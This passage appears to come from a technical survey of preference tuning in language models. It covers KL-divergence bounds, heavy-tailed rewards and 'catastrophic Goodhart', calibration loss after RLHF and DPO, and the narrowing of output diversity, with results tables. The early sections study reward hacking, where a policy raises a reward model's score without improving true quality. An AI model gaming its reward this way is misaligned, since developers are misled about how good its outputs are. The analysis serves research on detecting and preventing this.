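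A policy at 0.02 nats can therefore change an error rate by at most 10 percentage points, and one at 0.5 nats by at most 50. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points, so from there on it no longer rules out any change. Best-of-n reaches 2 nats when n is about 19, by the usual formula.

The ceiling is usually far above the actual change. In the worked example, the ceiling at 0.14 nats is 26 points, but the flawed share has moved by less than 5. The square-root formula shows that, under weak optimization, the change reaches the ceiling only if the quality is perfectly correlated with the reward and half of the reference model's answers have it.

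Knowing how common a behaviour is to begin with gives a tighter limit. To raise its share from p to q, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This limit holds above 2 nats. At 2 nats, a behaviour that starts in one answer in 1,000 can rise to at most about 39% of answers. Both limits apply only when the researcher measures the KL divergence on the same prompts as the quality.

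### When the reward has a heavy tail

The formula for the ideal policy assumes that Z_t is finite. If the reward has a heavy tail, Z_t is infinite at every positive t and the objective has no maximum. A heavy tail means that P(r > u) falls more slowly than any exponential as u increases, so exp(s·u)·P(r > u) grows without limit for every s > 0.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in this case some policies combine an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. One way to construct such a policy is to slightly raise the probability of answers whose reward exceeds a very high threshold. If the chance of a reward above u is 1/u³, for example, the reference model gives an answer scoring above a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 times has an average reward at least 10 points higher,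 but a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding u is e^(−u), gaining 10 points this way would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however high the threshold.

Such a policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time, so its true quality hardly changes unless true quality also has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means the policy is no better than the reference model, not that it is dangerous. Pinsker's inequality also applies, so other qualities scored from 0 to 1 barely change. A small KL divergence can therefore rule out large side effects on those qualities, but it doesn't guarantee that the gain in reward reflects a gain in true quality.

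The theorem requires the reward to have a finite average under the reference model and to depend only on the finished text. It doesn't require the reward model's errors to be independent of true quality. It proves that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL. They consider the failure more likely when developers cap the KL at a fixed value, but they don't prove this. A bounded reward prevents the failure.

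They also tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed rewards. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with seven billion, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards were approximately normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found none that a policy could exploit with only a small KL divergence from the original model. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results show no sign of the problem, but they come from two older models and may not hold for current ones.

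Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalizes making very rare answers common much more heavily. In the example with the 1/u³ tail, the second-order Rényi divergence is about 18 nats, against 0.0003 for KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as 1/u³. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, the Rényi penalty kept the reward more closely aligned with the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

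Light-tailed errors in a reward model don't guarantee that optimizing against it improves true quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that the ideal policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero, but their proof assumes that true quality has no upper bound and that the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on true quality, although they can't rule out that the reward models had heavy tails.

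Kwa and colleagues illustrate errors that depend on quality with a reward model that is right on average at every level of quality. True quality is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one unit of the average and scores all other answers perfectly. The answers with extreme rewards are then mostly middling ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average quality of the selected answers goes to 0. It should approach 1, because selection still favours the better end of the middling range, but it doesn't grow without limit as it would with independent errors.

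El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the error between a measure and the true goal determines whether optimizing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal or harmful to it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption that error and goal are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, true quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter, whatever the correlation between them. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mainly on low-quality answers, and strict selection drives true quality down to its minimum. Quality falls faster in this example when the error's tail is lighter. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which answers the errors fall on, as well as the shape of the tail.

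### What the ideal policy leaves out

The formula for π_t sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, but a language model produces all its answers with the same weights, so an update that makes one answer more probable also changes the probabilities of others. A small training step changes a quality by roughly the step size times the dot product of two gradients with respect to the weights, one of the average reward and the other of the quality. This product can be positive or negative even when the covariance is zero. Training can also change the relative probability of two answers to the same prompt that have equal rewards, whereas the ideal policy keeps it fixed.

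Training also only approximates the ideal policy. Some developers periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. In theory, k rounds of this at a penalty of β produce the same policy as one run at β/k, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). But in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that these resets led training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the weights affect the reward less and where the reward model was more accurate.

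Ackermann and colleagues observed the opposite pattern in a small model trained on school mathematics with another language model as the judge. The true reward collapsed as the gradient grew, and penalizing large gradients prevented the collapse. Their theory assumes continuous actions instead of text, so the evidence linking flatness to accuracy in language models comes mainly from experiments like these. If the link holds, two training methods could reach the same average reward with different side effects.

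The identities are also of little use for prompts outside the training set. If a policy was trained only on summaries, its answers to trivia questions were never rewarded, so the covariance calculated by scoring the reference model's trivia answers need not predict how the policy's answers change. Any change comes through the shared weights, as when InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in languages that were rare in its training data. Many tests of side effects use prompts of this kind, including exams and reading comprehension tasks that were not part of preference tuning.

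## Calibration of the model's confidence

Researchers usually measure calibration on trivia and exam questions, which preference tuning rarely covers. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

### Expected calibration error

The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

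ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it is 90% confident and gets 45 right, or 75%. On the other 40 it is 60% confident and gets 26 right, or 65%. Confidence and accuracy differ by 15 percentage points in the first bin and 5 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but ECE does not distinguish between the two.

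If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. ECE can then rise because the model grows more confident or because it gets more questions wrong.

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how researchers choose the confidence bins. A model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. Many researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

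### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to its answer or the confidence it expresses in words, such as "I'm 80% sure". Users normally see only the words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can be well calibrated by one measure and poorly by the other, and that tuned models' stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than their probabilities. The studies below all use probabilities, so they don't directly show how sure a tuned model sounds.

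Researchers can turn token probabilities into a confidence score in several ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For short written answers, some take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that answers don't score lower just because they are longer. This score is harder to interpret, since a three-token answer with a total probability of 86% gets a score of 95%.

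Another method is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) used this method for open-ended questions and label probabilities for classification tasks. One model, GLM-4 9B, had an ECE below 0.09 on all four classification tasks but 0.315 on trivia. An ECE therefore describes a model on a particular test and with a particular way of measuring confidence.

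### Why preference tuning can raise confidence

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference in calibration between training stages to what each stage optimizes. Pre-training and SFT reward a model for assigning high probability to the text in its training data. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, which favours calibration, but RLHF and DPO do not train the model to match those frequencies.

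Preference tuning can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a reference model assigns 60% probability to the more likely answer on each of a set of two-option questions, and that answer is correct 60% of the time. A reward model scores this answer one point higher than the other whether or not it is correct. Under the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, tuning at β = 0.5 multiplies the answer's odds by 7.4, which raises its probability to 92%. The answer is still correct only 60% of the time, so the ECE rises from zero to 0.32. A reward model that scored correct answers higher would raise accuracy as well.

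DPO has a more specific reason to keep pushing. Let Δ be how much the policy has increased the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The loss for one pair is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and its slope is

−β · σ(−βΔ)

The size of this slope is 0.5β at the start, 0.12β when βΔ reaches 2 and 0.007β when it reaches 5. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so further training always pushes toward a wider margin.

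If labelers disagreed about a pair, the loss would be lowest at a finite margin. For example, if three out of four people preferred the same answer, the minimum would be at βΔ = ln 3, or about 1.1. With only one verdict per pair, the data look unanimous and there is no finite optimum. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call the result preference collapse, because the policy favours one answer more strongly than people do. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter.

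DPO widens the margin between the preferred and rejected answers in its training data, but it is harder to prove that this effect carries over to other questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that DPO drives the gap between the two most likely first tokens towards infinity on facts the model doesn't know. The proof treats the margin between two training answers as if it were this first-token gap. But DPO can also widen the margin by making the rejected answer less likely or by changing many later tokens slightly. Whether the model becomes overconfident on trivia questions outside the training data therefore has to be tested empirically.

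### GPT-4 and the first curves

Few developers have published calibration results since OpenAI's before-and-after charts of GPT-4 in 2023. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured ECE while training with f-DPO, a method that replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of distance from the reference model. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, using six divergences and β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. ECE rose during training, but less with a larger β.

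These curves concern the model's confidence about which of two answers people preferred, so they measure preference collapse quite directly, but not factual knowledge. Wang and colleagues smoothed the curves, which would make a sudden jump look more gradual.

They give a theorem that limits the change in ECE. For KL divergence, the increase from the reference model to the tuned policy is at most the average over prompts of

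2 · √(2 · KL)

The limit is 0.2 at 0.005 nats and reaches 1, the highest possible ECE, at 0.125 nats. Beyond that, it excludes no possible ECE. Many tuned policies are several nats from their reference model, at least on the prompts used for tuning.

The theorem also seems to need an extra condition. Suppose a model gives 50% to each option on every yes-or-no question and picks its answers at random in those proportions. It is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. A second model gives the correct option 51%. The KL divergence between the two is only 0.0002 nats, so by the theorem the ECE should rise by at most 0.04. But this small change separates the right answers, now all given with 51% confidence, from the wrong ones, now all given with 49%, and the ECE rises to 0.49.

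### Five models before and after tuning

A September 2026 preprint by Huang and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on factual questions. They compared five pre-trained models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 questions from two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. Each model gave its most likely answer, and the researchers measured its confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They paid particular attention to confident errors, which are wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. For example, a tuned Qwen model named Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, with 99.5% confidence.

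| Model | ECE, before and after | Confident errors, before and after | Error rate at 95% confidence or more, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097, 0.378 | 97, 1,366 | 4%, 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042, 0.400 | 50, 1,768 | 3%, 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018, 0.262 | 38, 596 | 3%, 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017, 0.264 | 56, 560 | 3%, 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066, 0.371 | 104, 2,061 | 4%, 23% |

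The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the pre-trained models, partly because they gave two to four times as many high-confidence answers overall. The error rates in the last column, calculated from the paper's counts, adjust for this. A calibrated model would get at most 5% of its high-confidence answers wrong. All five pre-trained models met that standard, but none of the tuned models did.

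Tuned models normally receive questions in a chat template, a fixed format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. To test whether the template caused the overconfidence, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models the questions without it. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B and from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B. The pre-trained versions made 63, 18 and 92 confident errors, respectively.

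The researchers conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the effect. Judging by their counts, the template seems to play a larger role than this implies, since removing it eliminated about half of the excess errors for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for LLaMA. The comparison is also imperfect, because the pre-trained models' prompt included two worked examples and the tuned models' bare prompt did not.

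The models in each of the five pairs also differ by SFT and sometimes other training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. To isolate it, Huang and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model based on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Confident errors rose from 63 to 258 after SFT, to 621 after DPO and to 852 after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. DPO added the most errors, but SFT had already quadrupled the number. In the earlier comparison of one seven-billion-parameter model at three stages, the miscalibration appeared only after DPO.

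A similar sequence based on Mistral-7B shows how much the 95% cut-off matters. At that cut-off, the SFT version, which answered in longer sentences, made 13 confident errors, against 186 for the pre-trained model. With the cut-off at 80%, the SFT version made 1,473, against 1,341 for the pre-trained model.

### Ten epochs of DPO

Huang and colleagues then used DPO to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, for ten epochs on 3,000 preference pairs. They tested the model on all 22,267 questions after six of those epochs.

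| Epoch | ECE | Confident errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.282 | 1,630 | 47.6% |
| 2 | 0.301 | 1,745 | 47.2% |
| 3 | 0.324 | 1,890 | 46.8% |
| 5 | 0.354 | 2,045 | 45.8% |
| 8 | 0.391 | 2,409 | 43.8% |
| 10 | 0.410 | 2,137 | 42.9% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose at every measurement, by about two points per epoch at first and one point per epoch by the end. A gradient that shrinks without reaching zero would be expected to cause this slowing, although other training settings could also produce it. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence rose from about 76% to 84%. In that case, greater confidence explains about eight points of the 13-point rise in ECE, and lower accuracy explains the rest.

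Confident errors, those made with confidence above 95%, rose by almost half up to epoch 8 and then fell by 11%. ECE, which takes every answer into account, changed steadily in the same run. The model made about 200 more errors in total at epoch 10 than at epoch 8, so the fall in confident errors doesn't mean that it was recovering. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so the reversal may not be reproducible.

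Loosening the penalty had a smaller effect over a single epoch. ECE rose from 0.370 at β = 0.2 to 0.377 at β = 0.1 and 0.389 at β = 0.05, and confident errors rose from 1,595 to 1,701. Training on Anthropic's dialogue preferences instead of the usual dataset reduced the largest margin between training answers from 37 to 9. It also lowered ECE to 0.362 but raised the number of confident errors to 1,718, so the size of the training margin doesn't reliably predict the number of confident errors. On Qwen3-8B, DPO didn't produce the runaway growth in the first-token gap that the theory predicts.

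General knowledge declined less than trivia knowledge. After ten epochs, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 62.69% to 61.76%. Huang and colleagues list scores on a mathematics test and a science test that are identical to two decimal places before and after training, which would be surprising after so much training.

The paper's text and tables disagree in several other places:

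- Other tables put the ECE after one epoch at about 0.377, not 0.282. They give the starting model an ECE of 0.357, so it is unclear whether the first epoch made calibration better or worse.
- A separate table of error rates implies about 2,046 confident errors at epoch 3 and 2,231 at epoch 5, although it also shows the peak at epoch 8.
- In the main comparison of the five pairs, accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points after tuning. In a breakdown by dataset, it rises for every model listed.

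Both versions of that comparison show higher ECE in the tuned models than in the pre-trained ones, so this result is more reliable than the exact numbers or the change in accuracy.

### Repairs during and after training

Huang and colleagues' own fix is a bounded-margin training loss that caps βΔ. Once a pair reaches the cap, its gradient is exactly zero. The cap is at most 3.8 and is lower when the reference model is less certain of its first token. Varying the cap in this way probably matters little. In a smaller test on 2,000 questions, a fixed cap led to 142 confident errors and the adjustable versions to between 138 and 143, compared with 153 for ordinary DPO.

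Over ten epochs, the ceiling kept accuracy at about 47.6% and confident errors between 1,480 and 1,612, and the MMLU score didn't fall. ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363. It was lower with the bounded loss than under ordinary DPO, but it rose slightly faster between epochs 5 and 10. The reason is unclear, since neither accuracy nor the first-token gap changed much in that period.

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training. It divides the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, by a single number T, which developers choose using questions with known answers. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 98%, setting T = 2 reduces this to 88%. The model's top choice stays the same, so its accuracy does too. Temperature scaling doesn't change how preference tuning affects the underlying model's calibration, and a checkpoint with more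 DPO training may need a different T.

Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with calibration-aware fine-tuning, which trains an already aligned model to give the correct letters on multiple-choice questions. They used 3,000 training questions and four models with seven to eight billion parameters. On new questions from the same datasets, the aligned models had an expected calibration error between 0.14 and 0.20. Temperature scaling reduced this to between 0.06 and 0.11, and fine-tuning to between 0.02 and 0.07. On a different science exam, fine-tuning was much better than temperature scaling for two models, about equal for one and slightly worse for the other. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the fine-tuned models beat the original aligned models between 46% and 62% of the time, so fine-tuning didn't consistently undo the benefits of alignment.

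Calibration-aware fine-tuning also corrects calibration after preference tuning, but it changes the model's weights. Xiao and colleagues argue that a model can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy as long as its accuracy is below a threshold, which they define as the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model of that kind can reach. They have no way to calculate this threshold in advance. When they also trained the models on the text of the questions, accuracy on the original datasets rose sharply, to 83% or higher for three of the four models, but ECE was between 0.05 and 0.10 even with an added penalty on miscalibration.

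Xie and colleagues obtained a similar improvement with further SFT on Qwen3-4B, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. Average ECE over seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034. For open-ended tasks, they trained the model on its own correct answers, because training on the original answers to a set of school mathematics problems had reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. DPO and further reinforcement learning on the same data made the model's confidence less reliable.

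The SFT repair also raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, so the model became better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Rescaling can't do this on a yes-or-no question, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. This limitation is serious when the model is as confident in its errors as in its correct answers. Huang and colleagues examined the tuned Mistral model's answers with at least 95% confidence and found that discarding the least confident fifth raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7%.

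Developers can also take a weighted average of a model's parameters before and after alignment. This correction happens after training, but each weighting produces a new policy, so developers can measure ECE and the benefits of alignment at several points between the two models. Neither necessarily changes in proportion to the weighting. The method requires the parameters from before alignment, which Xiao and colleagues note are often unavailable to people working with a finished model.

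## Diversity of outputs

When preference tuning makes a model more confident in one answer, repeated samples become more alike. This does little harm if the question has one right answer and the model has found it. It does more harm when a user wants several story ideas, or when a hard problem may take several different attempts to solve.

### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

Suppose that 60% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, and the ideal policy multiplies A's odds by exp(0.41/β). If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the odds of A against B after tuning are

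(0.6/0.4)^(1/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that when there are two possible answers, each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), where p is the share of labelers who prefer it.

The table below also gives the effective number of answers, exp(H), where H = −Σ π(y)·ln π(y) is the policy's entropy. The effective number is 2 when both answers are equally likely and 1 when only one ever appears.

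| β | Share of A | Effective number of answers | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.85 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1.43 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Diversity hardly changes under weak optimization, then falls quickly between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, by which point almost none is left. A developer who tested only β = 1 would conclude that tuning was harmless. The KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, even when B has almost disappeared.

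According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, a response that an 80% majority prefers gets a probability of 99.9999%. This result assumes that training reaches the ideal policy and that the reward model keeps the Bradley-Terry scale.

Tuning can also increase diversity at first. If the reference model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but 60% of labelers prefer B, the two answers become equally likely at β = 0.18. Stronger optimization (lower β) then makes B more likely than A. B reaches 90% at about β = 0.09, where the policy is as narrow as it was before tuning.

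Whether the sharpening is a fault depends on why labelers disagree. If 40% of them hold a different view or prefer another style, the ideal policy nearly eliminates that view or style from its outputs. If that 40% made mistakes instead, favouring the majority removes noise. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in Anthropic's dialogue preferences, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error.

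### Why the target is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, extend the argument to any reward. Mode collapse is the usual name for a policy concentrating on one or a few kinds of answer. Under the ideal policy, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers is

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

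The formula makes the target policy narrow in two ways. When β is small, it turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. And whatever the value of β, answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model. For example, if the reference model gives one correct solution 99 times as often as another with the same reward, the target policy does too. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a better training algorithm would not prevent the collapse, because it would only bring the trained policy closer to this narrow target.

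Researchers disagree about which part of the objective reduces diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward and holds that the penalty only counteracts the loss. The formula supports the second account, because the ideal policy is the reference model when there is no reward and gives only the highest-scoring answers when there is no penalty.

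Slocum and colleagues do identify a real limitation of the penalty, which is that it combines two terms under one coefficient:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[ln π_ref(y)]

The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards answers that have high probability under the reference model. A developer who lowers β to let the tuned model move further from the reference model also lowers the reward for variety.

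*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability. The proof is correct, but in the example with an 80% majority, the minority answer keeps a probability of only about one in a million, so users would almost never see it.

Papers also disagree about the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty is a "reverse" KL, which averages over the policy's own answers. A "forward" KL averages over the other distribution's answers, so it heavily penalizes a policy for missing some of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of diversity to reverse KL and proposes a method that approximates forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward KL penalty can still produce a narrow target. The two positions are compatible, because *Beyond Mode Collapse* fits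 the policy to a new target distribution built from a group of sampled answers, rather than only changing the penalty.

Narrowing can also spread between prompts, which the formula for the ideal policy doesn't predict. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment in which reinforcement learning rewarded only automatically checked answers. If every answer to a question earns the same reward, the ideal policy leaves their probabilities unchanged. But the trained model gave fewer distinct answers than the base model even to questions it had never solved, where all its answers had earned the same reward. This is probably because the model uses the same weights for every question, so training it to concentrate on a rewarded answer to one question also narrows its answers to others.

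### Measuring variety

With two possible answers, entropy is easy to calculate. Stories and summaries can differ in wording, meaning or both, so researchers use several measures:

- **Distinct word sequences.** This is the number of different sequences of one to five words in a set of answers, adjusted so that short answers don't have an advantage. It captures variety in wording.
- **Embedding distance.** A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers, so identical answers score 0.
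- **The Vendi score.** This extends the effective number of answers to answers that partly resemble each other. Sixteen identical answers score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. If twelve are identical and the other four are copies of something unrelated, the score is about 1.75.
- **Logical diversity.** A classifier judges whether pairs of answers contradict or imply each other, and more contradictions mean a higher score. A set of answers can score well on this measure because the model is inconsistent.

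Researchers can apply any of these measures to many answers to one prompt, to see whether asking again gives a user something new. They can also apply them to single answers to many prompts, to see whether the model repeats the same style or content whatever the request. Higher sampling temperatures make the text more varied, so scores from experiments run at different temperatures are not directly comparable.

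### RLHF on summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made the first detailed comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF at β = 0.05, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of each post varied much less in wording and meaning, but their logical diversity did not change meaningfully.

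They also tested five sizes of an older model, OPT. After RLHF, the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, wrote nearly the same summary of a given post every time. The embedding distance between summaries of the same post was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF, and the score for distinct word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.07.

Variety across outputs for different posts changed much less. For the smallest OPT model, the embedding distance was 0.73 after SFT and 0.63 after RLHF, but for the largest it was 0.73 after both. RLHF made LLaMA's answers to different posts slightly more alike, which Kirk and colleagues describe as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF has this effect across prompts. Best-of-16 didn't reduce the variety of LLaMA's wording or meaning across posts, so selection by the reward model alone can't explain the LLaMA result. Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful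 difference in diversity, possibly because the measures suit short texts better.

The most surprising result came from training LLaMA with penalty coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Larger penalties gave less diversity per post and generally worse summaries, even though they should keep the policy closer to the SFT model, whose outputs were much more varied.

The trend can't continue indefinitely if training works as intended, because the ideal policy approaches the SFT model as β grows. Kirk and colleagues don't explain the result, but training may have responded to only part of the KL penalty. The term E_π[ln π_ref(y)] is highest for a policy that always gives the reference model's single most probable answer, and only the entropy term opposes this. If training responded more to this term than to the entropy term, a larger β would have made the policy narrower. The entropy and final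 KL of each run would help test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report them for the sweep. Its error bars show variation between posts, not between training runs.

In other experiments, a larger KL penalty increased diversity, as expected. *SuperHF* (2023) describes a method that replaces reinforcement learning with repeated supervised training. Without a KL penalty, the model reached the highest reward but gave very similar answers. With a coefficient of 0.35, its answers were about as varied as the base model's, and its reward was slightly lower. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared two settings of ordinary RLHF and also found more diversity with the larger penalty. Kirk and colleagues' result therefore probably doesn't hold in general, but it shows that a developer can't assume that raising β will restore variety.

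### Losses by training stage in Olmo 3

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, so their results don't show how much diversity SFT had already removed. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) started from the pre-trained model instead. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, coding and story writing.

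Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct answers directly. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining at the end |
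|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In both versions, SFT removed more diversity than DPO, the only stage in the table that uses preferences. This is strong evidence against blaming preference tuning alone. In Think's stories, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model was expressing similar content in more varied language. The losses in diversity were especially large on prompts about contested values, where narrowing can also affect which opinions a model expresses.

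DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity that Think still had after SFT, but more than a third of what Instruct still had. After DPO, both had between 34% and 39% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little diversity left to lose because its SFT data came from only two teacher models, whereas Instruct's came from a wider range of sources.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the number of teachers. Instruct's SFT started from a Think model that had already been through SFT, so its diversity rose during that stage, from 38% of the base level to 62%. The −38 in the table is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The DPO datasets also differed. Karouzos and colleagues did rule out one alternative explanation, that Think's answers are more alike because it writes out its reasoning. When they suppressed the reasoning, diversity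 barely changed on most tasks, while accuracy fell by up to 32 percentage points.

Comparing the stages does not isolate the effect of optimization strength, because each stage changes the data, the training objective and the starting model. The study also includes only one strength of DPO for each version. Measuring how DPO's effect varies with strength would require several checkpoints from within that stage, or several values of β with the same data and starting model.

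A third group of models, RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO and used only reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, more likely because they skipped the earlier stages than because they had no penalty. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the KL penalty can help to preserve diversity, but Think and Instruct also had no penalty in their reinforcement learning stage, and Instruct lost diversity there. However, the RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

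### How much of the loss is wrong answers

A model's outputs become less diverse when it stops making mistakes, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from a loss of diversity among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If the distance drops just as much among correct answers, removing errors doesn't explain the drop.

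Among correct answers alone, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one coding test and less than 10% on another, HumanEval. The rest of the drop came from the removal of wrong answers. The HumanEval figure may understate the narrowing, because embeddings of meaning can miss differences in how programs work. A measure of program structure suggested that the Think model's correct HumanEval solutions were quite uniform, although the paper compares them with the base model's solutions to the other coding test.

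Even useful narrowing of a model's outputs reduces the benefit of sampling repeatedly. On school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4 points. Think had less room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but its 16 answers also provided little independent evidence. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate.

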